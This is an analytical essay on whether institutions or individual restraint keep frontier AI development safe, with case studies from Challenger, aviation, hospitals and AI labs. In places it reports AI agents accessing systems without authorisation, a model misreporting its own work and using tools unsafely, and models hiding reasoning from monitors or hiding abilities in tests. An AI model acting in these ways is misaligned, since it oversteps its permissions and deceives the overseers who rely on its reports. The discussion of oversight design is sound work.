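Rewards can undo a company's safety culture. If a company pays bonuses for launches and only praises caution, its staff will learn that launches matter more. It could instead have someone outside the product team judge testers on how thorough they are, or hold back part of the launch bonus until customers have used the model for a year. Paying people for low incident counts is a bad idea because the easiest way to earn the money is to report fewer incidents.

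### The Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, joined a conference call with NASA about the next morning's launch. The forecast was very cold for Florida. Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints, so that hot gas could burn through. They recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far.

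NASA's managers objected strongly, and Thiokol asked for a break to discuss it privately. During the break, a senior Thiokol manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then reversed the recommendation without the engineers' agreement. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven astronauts died.

Boisjoly had also warned in writing six months earlier that a failed seal could cost lives. He did nearly everything supporters of individual restraint could ask, warning the right people in time about a danger he understood better than almost anyone, but the launch went ahead.

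In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed the disaster to the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to regard something that should not happen as normal because nothing terrible follows. The O-rings were not supposed to be damaged at all, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one. They studied the damage, concluded that the seal had enough margin, and approved further flights. Later erosion was sometimes worse, but each safe return seemed to confirm that the shuttle could tolerate it. Vaughan found that people had mostly followed NASA's rules. Thiokol's engineers had helped to justify the earlier flights.

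A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th. If every launch had carried a 4% risk of disaster, there would still have been about a 38% chance (0.96²⁴) of the first 24 all succeeding. AI developers have even shorter records. If a company cuts its tests short before ten releases, and each release has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the company has about a 35% chance of avoiding disaster in all ten.

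The engineers also had better evidence than they managed to present. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found heat damage to the O-rings on all four flights launched below 65°F (18°C), but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

C(7,4) / C(24,4) = 35 / 10,626

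or about one in 300. The engineers' charts concentrated on flights with damage, so they left out the many warm flights without any, which made the pattern clear. They also felt that NASA was asking them to prove the launch was unsafe, when contractors normally had to show that it was safe. An evaluator who finds that a model can break into a hospital's network is in the same position if her manager won't delay the launch until she proves that somebody will attack a hospital.

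NASA reorganised its safety work after Challenger. In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and another seven astronauts, after a piece of insulating foam hit the wing during launch. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and managers had begun to treat it as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was still in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers refused the request. The investigators concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

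### Evidence from aviation, nuclear power and hospitals

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting system in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports, and it removes the names before the FAA sees the reports. Pilots became more willing to report because their reports went to NASA, not because they had become more honest. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The system now receives about 100,000 reports a year.

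It is hard to show how many lives the voluntary reporting system for pilots has saved. A rise in reports could mean that flying has become more dangerous or that pilots are more willing to report problems. An alliance of US airlines, manufacturers and government agencies says that the risk of dying on a commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Its members relied heavily on shared safety data, but better equipment for warning pilots about high ground was also becoming more common.

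Stephanie Morrow and colleagues tried to measure safety culture in nuclear power directly, using a survey of 2,876 workers at nearly all US nuclear plants. Plants with higher culture scores tended to have better safety records at the time of the survey, but the scores were less clearly related to later performance. A good safety record may therefore lead workers to rate their plant's culture more highly, rather than a good culture improving the record. A well-rated plant can also have serious problems. Regulators had considered the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio a good performer before workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining.

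The best evidence that culture can change comes from hospitals, though the evidence is mixed. In Michigan, 103 intensive care units adopted a short checklist for inserting tubes into large veins, along with a programme to improve their safety culture. Nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step. Within 18 months, the average rate of bloodstream infections fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days with a tube in place. But the study had no comparison group, and when England tried a similar programme, infections fell about as fast in units still waiting to join.

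In a study of US veterans' hospitals, surgical deaths fell by 18% in 74 hospitals that trained whole operating teams to brief one another and challenge mistakes, compared with 7% in 34 hospitals that had not yet had the training. The hospitals were not randomly assigned to the training, so the trained ones may have differed in other ways.

Surgical checklists show how a good practice can have less effect once it is required. In a trial in eight cities around the world, deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when teams began using one. Ontario then told all its hospitals to use a surgical checklist, and they reported almost complete compliance. Across 101 of them, deaths fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could easily be chance. Researchers still argue about why, but one plausible explanation is that many teams in Ontario ticked the boxes without having the conversations the checklist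 was supposed to start.

### The Manchester interviews

*Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers* (Vlasceanu and Collins, 2026) reports interviews with AI and software engineers at start-ups, large technology companies, financial firms and university research teams. The researchers used grounded theory, building their categories from what participants said instead of testing a hypothesis fixed in advance. Their central category is "ethical awareness without ethical agency". Engineers knew about the harms their systems could do and often knew which safeguards they wanted, but could not put them in place.

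The study identifies five obstacles. Engineers who work far from the end users feel less responsible for them. Companies hand ethical questions over to tools and checkboxes. Their leaders reward speed over rigour. Commercial pressure wears down people's motivation over the years. Engineers also have to make ethical judgements they haven't been trained to make. One participant thought all the concerns were valid but that "none of them get raised".

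The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes "compliance theatre", in which an organisation displays its commitment to ethics without consistently acting on it. Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the research, says that training individual engineers harder will not solve the problem. She and her colleagues want companies to change how people raise concerns, who has to deal with them, and whether careful testing earns recognition. They also want regulators to check whether companies use their safeguards, not just whether the paperwork exists.

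The university's announcement doesn't give the number of interviews, and studies of this kind are usually small. They can show how a problem works but not how common it is, and the researchers plan a larger survey. Engineers who blame their employer for their silence may also overestimate what they would do with more support, much as the students in Amsterdam overestimated themselves. Still, the Manchester findings fit well with those of Widder and colleagues. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) also found that people who raise ethical issues at technology companies take on great personal risk.

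The conclusion about training is stronger than the interviews support. The researchers did not compare trained engineers with untrained ones, and one of the five obstacles they identified is a lack of training. The evidence from the veterans' hospitals suggests a narrower conclusion, that teaching a tester about ethics may achieve little if her manager ignores her, but it may be worth training them together so that she learns to object clearly and her manager learns to listen.

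### What is known about frontier developers

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted by the industry and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity. The survey is weak evidence about frontier developers because "AI workers" is a very broad group and the question covered concerns about accuracy and capability as well as safety. The 82% figure would count someone who once let an exaggerated sales slide pass the same as someone who hid a dangerous test result.

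Journalists have found much more specific worries. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports from more than two dozen sources that many employees at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Some also accuse management of putting the race ahead of safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's summary of the same story, *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026). *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) had already described similar fears in March 2024, as recorded in a report commissioned by the US government.

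The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) counted sixteen cases over about a year in which insiders raised safety concerns anonymously through journalists. Like Edmondson's drug errors, these leaks are hard to interpret. Staff may be talking to reporters because nobody inside the company listens, or because they work at places where people discuss danger freely and some of it gets out. The anonymity suggests the first explanation, but senior researchers at Anthropic publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon under their own names, which suggests the second, at least at that company. AIWI and Coventry University have also been surveying staff at frontier developers. AIWI has promised not to rank companies, which gives respondents less reason to flatter their employer.

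Outside ratings cover more companies but rely mostly on documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%. On risk culture, eight of the twelve scored 10% or lower, and seven scored zero for involving internal auditors. A company with excellent but unwritten safety habits would score badly under this method, while skilled policy writing might be enough to score well.

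The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to measuring culture because its seven reviewers also considered how companies had treated people who spoke up. They gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+. Four of the other five companies failed. Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but the company had enforced an agreement that barred someone from criticising it. Reviewers also found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba did not match their policies. The policies were weakest on what happens after a report, such as how the company investigates it. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades do not reflect OpenAI's pauses in August or its dismissal of three safety researchers in October.

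The companies' own accounts are more favourable. OpenAI prohibits retaliation and has run its anonymous hotline since April 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of developers, sets out answers from four companies, all of which said they protect people who report in good faith without being certain. These promises are worth having, but they describe rules and do not show whether a tester at OpenAI, for example, expects her manager to welcome bad news.

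### Telling a real culture from a claimed one

Safety culture is a broad idea that covers everything from hotlines to bonuses, so almost any company can claim a strong one without doing anything in particular. Safety researchers have tried to make the idea more precise by describing stages. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out one such scale. It runs from "pathological" organisations, which respond to problems with blame and denial, through reactive, bureaucratic and proactive ones, to "generative" organisations, which look for hidden weaknesses before they cause an accident. The paper argues that auditors should assess whether an AI company looks for these weaknesses, not only whether it has policies.

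The labels alone won't help much, since a company can call itself generative. An auditor would learn more by picking ten warnings at random from the past year and finding out who answered each one, how long it took and what changed. She could also check what happened to the pay of people who had halted a run, and ask testers privately what they concluded about a model, then compare their answers with the published safety report. A company could prepare for some of these checks, but it would be difficult to pass them all without improving.

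By this standard, OpenAI's executives responded badly to the warning about poor monitoring when they said that testing had to move fast. That exchange resembles the Challenger call, though a single case can't show how OpenAI usually treats warnings.

### A hazard that nobody fully understands

A more fundamental objection is that methods from aviation and nuclear power assume knowledge that AI developers do not have. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, an essay by a safety researcher who used to work alongside engineers on missile guidance and space probes, describes the knowledge those engineers need. They know exactly what a device should do and in what conditions. They understand it well enough to predict its measurements, and they test it partly to find out where their predictions are wrong. No one could write an equally exact specification for an AI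 system that founds and runs a company, because the system's value would lie in doing things nobody had thought of.

A commenter on the essay suggests starting with narrow tasks, such as making a model resist a certain kind of attack 99.99% of the time. The author compares this to engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain, but still considers these engineering practices the bare minimum for getting something right the first time and thinks developers must find a way to apply them.

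The objection weakens the case for safety engineering more than the case for safety culture. People can report that a model tried to leave its sandbox without having a complete theory of how it works. NASA did not fully understand its O-rings either, and that was a good reason to listen to Boisjoly's warnings about them. In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor and the computing researcher Ewa Luger argue that no field has ever got ahead of a technology's risks by discarding existing knowledge about safety. Another commenter on the essay mentions the engineer Nancy Leveson, whose method starts from the outcomes that must not happen and the conditions that make them possible. A developer using it could forbid any test of hacking ability on a computer with a route to the internet, even without knowing what the model would try.

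Learning from near misses is still less reliable for AI than for aircraft. Stelling and colleagues note that some harms from AI could be irreversible, and that a model might hide dangerous abilities during tests. A faulty seal does not change its behavior because it is being tested. An AI company could therefore have open, careful staff and no recorded near misses, and still be in serious danger.

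### Competition and outside pressure

Even a good safety culture may not survive competition between companies. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous, in some cases because competitors might not pause. An engineer who has seen executives abandon a public promise will be less confident that they will back her if she delays a launch. David Robinson gave OpenAI's rush from launch to launch as a reason for resigning.

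After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, because they feared that another bad accident at any plant could close them all. The institute rated each plant and shared the ratings with the industry's chief executives. Unplanned shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s, although new rules and better equipment probably also helped.

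Peer pressure sometimes failed. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 government regulators ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty, and its owner's top executives later lost their jobs.

AI developers have less reason to help one another than US electricity companies had, because most of those companies were local monopolies and could share a safety lesson without losing customers. Airlines are a closer comparison, because they compete fiercely and their pilots still report near misses to a common system. But airlines also have a regulator that can ground their aircraft. AI developers could set up a similar reporting system now, with a neutral body to remove names and technical secrets, as NASA does for pilots. Without a legal duty to take part, however, a company could withdraw as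 soon as its reports became embarrassing.

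## Who has the power to stop an AI project

A decision right is the recognised authority to approve or stop a step, such as a regulator's authority to ground an airline's aircraft. An engineer at a frontier developer may be able to halt a training run for an afternoon, but someone else decides whether to resume it and whether to release the model to the public. How far outsiders can rely on that decision-maker depends partly on the person's character and partly on the terms of their appointment.

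### What makes a decision right real

Under many safety rules, "the company" will not release a model until its risks are acceptable. No particular person has to approve the release, so after a disaster each executive can point to a meeting where the others seemed to agree. Giving one person the power to approve or block releases removes that excuse, but that person also needs information. A safety chief who never hears that a model broke into a copy of a hospital's network cannot object to its release for that reason. She should also have no stake in the launch, because if she would lose a bonus by blocking it, the company still depends on her self-control. And if the chief executive can dismiss her right after she blocks a release, she will probably be able to use that power only once.

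What happens by default also matters when nobody knows enough to decide. In September 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Under the law of the time, a company could start selling a drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey kept returning the application as incomplete because she thought the evidence of safety was poor, although she didn't know that thalidomide harmed unborn children. The manufacturer contacted the agency about 50 times to hurry her along. The drug injured more than 10,000 children worldwide but very few in the United States. In 1962 Congress changed the default, so that manufacturers had to wait for the agency's approval.

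AI developers face the same choice of default, since tests on a new model are often inconclusive. If a model fails in all 20 attempts to break into the hospital network, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, because a model with that rate would fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰). A company that launches unless somebody proves danger would go ahead after those 20 failures, while one that required equally strong evidence of a success rate below 1% would need about 300 failures in a row. The second company's testers would not have to argue for more testing, so it could happen even if they were as timid as the first company's.

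### "Who Can Say No?"

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that people are giving away control of AI, one delegation at a time, until nobody is in a position to refuse. It distinguishes technical control, the ability to stop a system, from institutional control, which requires identifiable people with the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. At present, developers both build the systems and make the decisions about them, outside evaluators can warn but cannot stop a system, and governments can regulate only within their borders.

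The authority to stop a project may not help if the person who holds it learns of a problem too late. In May 2026 OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from AI agents under test, but they did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. In the meantime, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. For about two months, even someone with full authority to halt the tests would have seen little reason to do so.

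The paper asks developers to say publicly who inside the company can reject a project and who is accountable for approving one; who outside the company checks the decision and what they can do if they disagree; and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. An answer counts only if it includes a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a way to stop the project that someone has used or tested. A company could truthfully answer that it has never stopped a project, but describing a process would not be enough.

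A company could publish these answers next week without anyone's agreement. Later, a contract would give an outside supervisor the authority to halt certain actions, such as very large training runs. Legislation would make the arrangement last. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want developers to publish how long each generation of models took to build and how long independent reviewers took to check it, and to delay the next step until reviewers have finished specified checks on the last one.

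Naming the people who can stop an AI project is a sensible place to start, though there is little evidence that it would work. The paper lists fifty older ways of blocking a decision or action, from referees to the two keys needed to launch a nuclear missile, but presents them as illustrations, not as proof that the same thing would work for AI. Three of its four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind. Naming people can also backfire. For example, surgeons judged on their patients' death rates may refuse the sickest patients. The paper therefore proposes judging decision-makers on whether they used the available evidence properly, not on how things turned out.

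### Thresholds and safety committees

A release threshold reduces the need for self-control because the company decides in advance which test results call for action. OpenAI reports in its May 2026 governance framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. This makes caution the default, but only to a limited extent, because crossing a threshold triggers stronger safeguards rather than a ban, as with OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra. The hard decision is whether those safeguards are good enough.

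Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, decides whether a project goes ahead. Leadership also appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group to one-year terms. The framework explicitly lets leadership decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The chief executive has good access to the evidence, but he is also one of the people with most to gain from a launch, and his advisers need his approval to keep their seats. The board can reverse his decisions.

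A clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards after a rival's reckless release, but only if it first judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change, and stays more protective than the rival. These are good conditions, and stricter than critics sometimes suggest. But staying safer than a reckless company is a weak requirement, and the same leadership decides whether it has met all three.

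### The board that removed Sam Altman

In 2023 OpenAI's board had about as strong a formal right to decide as a company can grant. A non-profit controlled the business, the independent directors held no equity, and their main duty was to humanity rather than to investors. On 17 November four of the six directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave the public almost no details.

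Within days of Altman's removal, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many also had money at stake in a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned five days after he was removed, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

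This was the kind of mass refusal to work that supporters of individual restraint admire, but the employees used it to overturn a decision by the body responsible for restraining the company. Some may have believed that the board was making OpenAI less safe. Either way, a board cannot do much with its legal authority if the staff and the main investor can rebuild the business somewhere else.

The episode is a weaker test of whether a board can stop a dangerous model. A law firm hired by OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion, and that they fired Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes and that directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If she is right, they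 also lacked the information they needed to use their authority well. A board that could show the staff a specific, documented danger might have kept more of them on its side.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's *Form S-1*, dated 26 October 2026, registers its shares for sale to the public. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the form describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects most of the board and whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a separate share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

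Anthropic's trust structure could make caution much easier for directors, since impatient shareholders can't vote them out for delaying a launch. It also concentrates authority in a small group, as Popular AI points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that founders and employees can still overrule the trust together, and that the trust looks like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety.

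Choosing directors is also a slow way to stop a project. If the trustees learned on Monday that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model on Friday, they could probably do little except urge the directors to step in. The trust would be a stronger safeguard if one of those directors had standing authority to delay a release and a duty to tell the trustees whenever executives asked for an exception.

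### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the model was better than its predecessors at finishing long tasks without help, but worse at being honest about what it had done and at asking for permission before continuing. It sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

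This is good evidence that a developer's own process can stop a valuable product. Researchers raised concerns during testing, and the company acted on them. As far as outsiders know, nobody had to resign or leak a document first. In that respect it went much better than the Challenger call.

OpenAI had other reasons to stop. Customers dislike an agent that misreports its own work, so the model's faults made it a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company had paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier, after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, and that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. It is hard to know whether OpenAI would have shelved a model that endangered strangers but pleased its users.

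Outsiders also can't check the bar that the model missed. The April 2025 framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities such as hacking but none for deception, although it mentions low levels of deception as one possible safeguard. A public threshold would have made it harder for OpenAI to lower the bar for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November. OpenAI may not have lowered it, but the public has only the company's word for that.

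Authority over releases alone may also come too late. The employees Mills spoke to were debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and whether to train new ones at all. A model that is never released can still escape its sandbox or help build its successor, and outsiders are less likely to hear about it. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed pre-training of a recent model to improve security. Somebody therefore needs the authority to stop training and internal use as well.

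Several employees thought their bosses had lost touch with how serious the risks were, though anonymous sources can't establish how common that view is. The sources also described internal models that hide their reasoning or mislead monitors about it. If that is right, even an executive who badly wants to make the safe decision may not have the information to do so.

### Why one company's restraint may fail in a race

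Executives often say that if they stop, a less careful rival will win. In a simple model of this argument, two equally capable developers, A and B, race to build a system so powerful that only the first to finish matters. Each values a safe win at 100, a safe win by the other at 20, and a disaster at 0. A careful developer never causes a disaster. One that hurries always beats a careful rival but has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. If both go at the same pace, each wins half the time. The table gives A's average payoff first, then B's.

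| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 60, 60 | 14, 70 |
| **A hurries** | 70, 14 | 42, 42 |

Whatever B does, A does better by hurrying. A gets 70 instead of 60 if B holds back, and 42 instead of 14 if B also hurries. B has the same incentive, so both hurry and get 42, although each would have got 60 if both had held back. For everyone else, the chance of disaster is 30% whether one developer hurries or both do, so A's restraint protects nobody unless B also holds back.

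In *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper from the 2010s, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed a more flexible version in which each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed. They found that the danger can grow with the number of teams and with how much each dislikes losing to the others. More surprisingly, it also grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to cut corners. This finding is a problem for Rosenbacke and colleagues, who say their first step discloses no information about capabilities. Rivals could infer something about how fast a company is moving from a published build time.

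Small changes to the numbers can make restraint worthwhile. If each developer valued the other's safe victory at 60, both would get 80 by being careful, and neither could gain by hurrying alone. Each would still hurry if it expected the other to, so they would need a way to check on each other. Better evidence of danger can also help. If both believed that hurrying carried a risk above 40%, hurrying alone would yield less than 60. An expected penalty of more than 28 for hurrying would make care the better choice whatever the rival did, even if neither developer became more virtuous.

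The real race has no single finish line, and OpenAI could shelve one model and release another within about two months without dropping out. The table is therefore a poor guide to delaying a single product, but a better one to a long halt in training, which could make a company lose its place among the leaders. Even then, it describes what happens without an agreement or a regulator, which is a reason to want one rather than an excuse to hurry.

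### Liability

Courts can penalize developers by making them pay for the damage they cause. Liability makes caution the profitable choice, so safety relies less on self-control. It also doesn't require legislators to predict exactly what will go wrong. But victims have to show what caused their loss, and the payment comes after the harm. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor, notes that people who sue technology companies have had little success so far.

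Liability works worst for the largest disasters. A release might earn a company $5 billion but have a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, four times what the company would earn. But if the company is worth $300 billion, no court can collect more than that, so its expected liability is only $3 billion and the release looks profitable. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers inspected developers and refused to cover reckless ones, though insurers would want to cap their own losses too.

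### Evaluators without a veto

An outside evaluator can help before anyone gets hurt. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out the terms for one of the four organisations now assessing OpenAI from inside the company. Six people will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. Their access has agreed limits, but OpenAI has agreed that they may explain those limits publicly, which makes it harder for the company to present a narrow check as a full one.

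Rosenbacke and colleagues compare such evaluators unfavourably with bank supervisors, who do not depend on the bank's goodwill for their pay. Supervisors can also escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and everyone knows that an order may come. An evaluator who works inside a company and has the right to publish can embarrass the company but cannot stop a launch. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) itself warns that evaluations may achieve little if they have little influence on decisions.

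A contract could give evaluators a veto. Before the US had a central bank, the New York clearing house examined its member banks by agreement and expelled those that failed. Expulsion hurt because banks needed the clearing house to settle payments with one another. An AI developer that left a voluntary scheme would lose nothing comparable unless customers, insurers or the companies that rent out computing power refused to deal with it.

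### Regulators who can block a model

As of 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, and none had become law. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ most in what happens when the government does nothing.

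Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act most clearly prohibits release by default, since a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Its regulator could still block a model, but might find it harder to justify doing so without a standard to apply. The SAFE AI Act would intervene earlier in development by putting government evaluators inside AI companies and letting the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It is only a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

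A regulator with these powers would make safety depend much less on people inside a company. An executive could tell investors that the law requires a delay and that American rivals face the same rule. The tester would have to be honest with the government's evaluator, but would not have to persuade her boss. Foreign developers could still carry on, so the race would continue between countries.

Regulators can also fail to use the powers they have. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad authority over it, but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. An official who blocks a safe AI model will hear from its developer and customers within hours, while the people she protects by blocking a dangerous one will never know she did, so she is under pressure to approve. Requiring her to publish her reasons for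 approving a model, as well as for blocking one, would slightly reduce that pressure.

A long delay can also harm people, since it may leave hospitals with security flaws that the model could have found. A regulator should therefore be able to approve limited uses, such as access for security teams, and not just a full release or none.

### Licensing engineers

Sharma proposes giving engineers some of this power through licensing. Only licensed engineers could build commercial AI products. They would have to show that they were competent and follow binding technical and ethical standards, and a professional tribunal could punish malpractice. An engineer whose manager told her to rush a launch could reply that she might lose her licence. Sharma's main example is the hundreds of AI tools that developers produced for COVID-19, some in under four weeks. Researchers who reviewed the tools found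 basic errors and judged none ready for patients.

The licensing proposal's biggest attraction is that it gives companies less reason to replace an engineer who refuses to remove a safeguard. If engineers are unlicensed, the company can find someone less careful. A licensed replacement would risk the same penalty for removing the safeguard, so the company would gain much less by hiring one. Licensed engineers would also need less courage to refuse, because obeying could end their careers.

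Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher of technology, was more cautious in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019). He suggested licensing people who develop high-risk systems, but argued that AI lacks much of what makes medical ethics work. Doctors and patients broadly share an aim, the patient's health, whereas developers often work for companies whose interests differ from the public's. He also warned that a focus on professional conduct can lead people to blame a few unethical individuals for the failures of a business. In the hospital case, a tribunal could punish the tester who signed a misleading report without punishing the manager who demanded it. To prevent this, the licensing rules would have to cover whoever approves the release.

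Another scholar, Bryan Choi, doubts that courts can hold AI engineers to a professional standard of care when their field is young and has not agreed on one. Sharma replies that the field would develop standards by professionalising. That may work eventually, but a tribunal needs a standard to judge people by in the meantime. Members of a profession may also keep newcomers out to protect their own incomes, a danger Sharma acknowledges.

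A licence doesn't reliably help people resist pressure from a paying client either. Arthur Andersen's licensed accountants approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, which paid the firm millions. Most US states also don't require licences for engineers who work for manufacturers, and a similar exemption for AI companies would defeat the purpose of licensing. As AI does more of the work of building AI, an engineer could also vouch for code that no person has read. Licensing therefore seems more promising for the few people who sign test reports and release decisions than for everyone who writes code.

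### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is a challenge to the view that institutions can be relied on for safety. Aviation had detailed rules and a regulator that could refuse to certify an aircraft, but two of the planes still crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

Boeing had fitted the MAX with MCAS, software that could push the nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor at a time. On both flights the sensor gave false readings and the software repeatedly forced the nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that 39% of respondents to an internal survey in 2016 had perceived potential undue pressure.

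Boeing also had a strong reason to play down MCAS, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator training for pilots. When Boeing made the software more powerful late in development, it did not properly inform the FAA officials deciding on pilot training. The officials with authority therefore didn't know enough about the change, and many of the people who did were not independent of Boeing.

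The FAA's conduct after the first crash is harder to excuse. Its own analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had warned pilots how to respond, and although it undoubtedly had the power to ground the fleet, it kept to its default of letting the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came about three months after the analysis.

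Individual restraint did not prevent the crashes either. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. In 2018, before the first crash, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, urged the head of the 737 programme to halt production. He was worried about the quality of rushed work, not about MCAS, but he was treated much as Roger Boisjoly had been at Thiokol, and production continued.

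Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that someone other than the manufacturer must do the checking. That is mostly right, though complete separation would deprive the regulator of expertise. The FAA relied on Boeing's staff partly because they knew the aircraft best, and an AI regulator would probably know even less relative to the developers it supervised. In 2020 Congress kept the system of delegation but gave the FAA more say over which company employees act for it, and barred companies from interfering with them. The MAX shows how a strong institution can decay, but passengers on large airliners are still very safe by historical standards, so it doesn't suggest that they would be better off trusting Boeing's engineers without a regulator.

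### Whether institutions can do without conscientious people

Even automatic stopping rules depend on individual judgment and restraint. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that rules "relocate" discretion instead of eliminating it. Stock exchanges stop trading automatically when prices fall by a set amount, and a developer could program its computers to end a training run when a monitor detects an escape attempt. But someone still has to choose the trigger, keep the monitor accurate and resist switching it off when it becomes annoying.

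An institution staffed entirely by dishonest people would therefore fail, but institutions require less virtue than individual restraint does. Kelsey had to be stubborn for more than a year because the law before 1962 favoured the manufacturer. Under the new law, an ordinary reviewer could have kept thalidomide off the market just by not approving an incomplete application.

Institutions also affect how many conscientious people stay. A tester who sees executives override her results every time will probably leave or record them less carefully. At a company where a bad result delays the launch, her job requires only honesty, which is much easier to find than heroism. A company or government still needs someone like Kelsey in the few positions with the power to stop a project, and it should assume that it will sometimes choose the wrong person.
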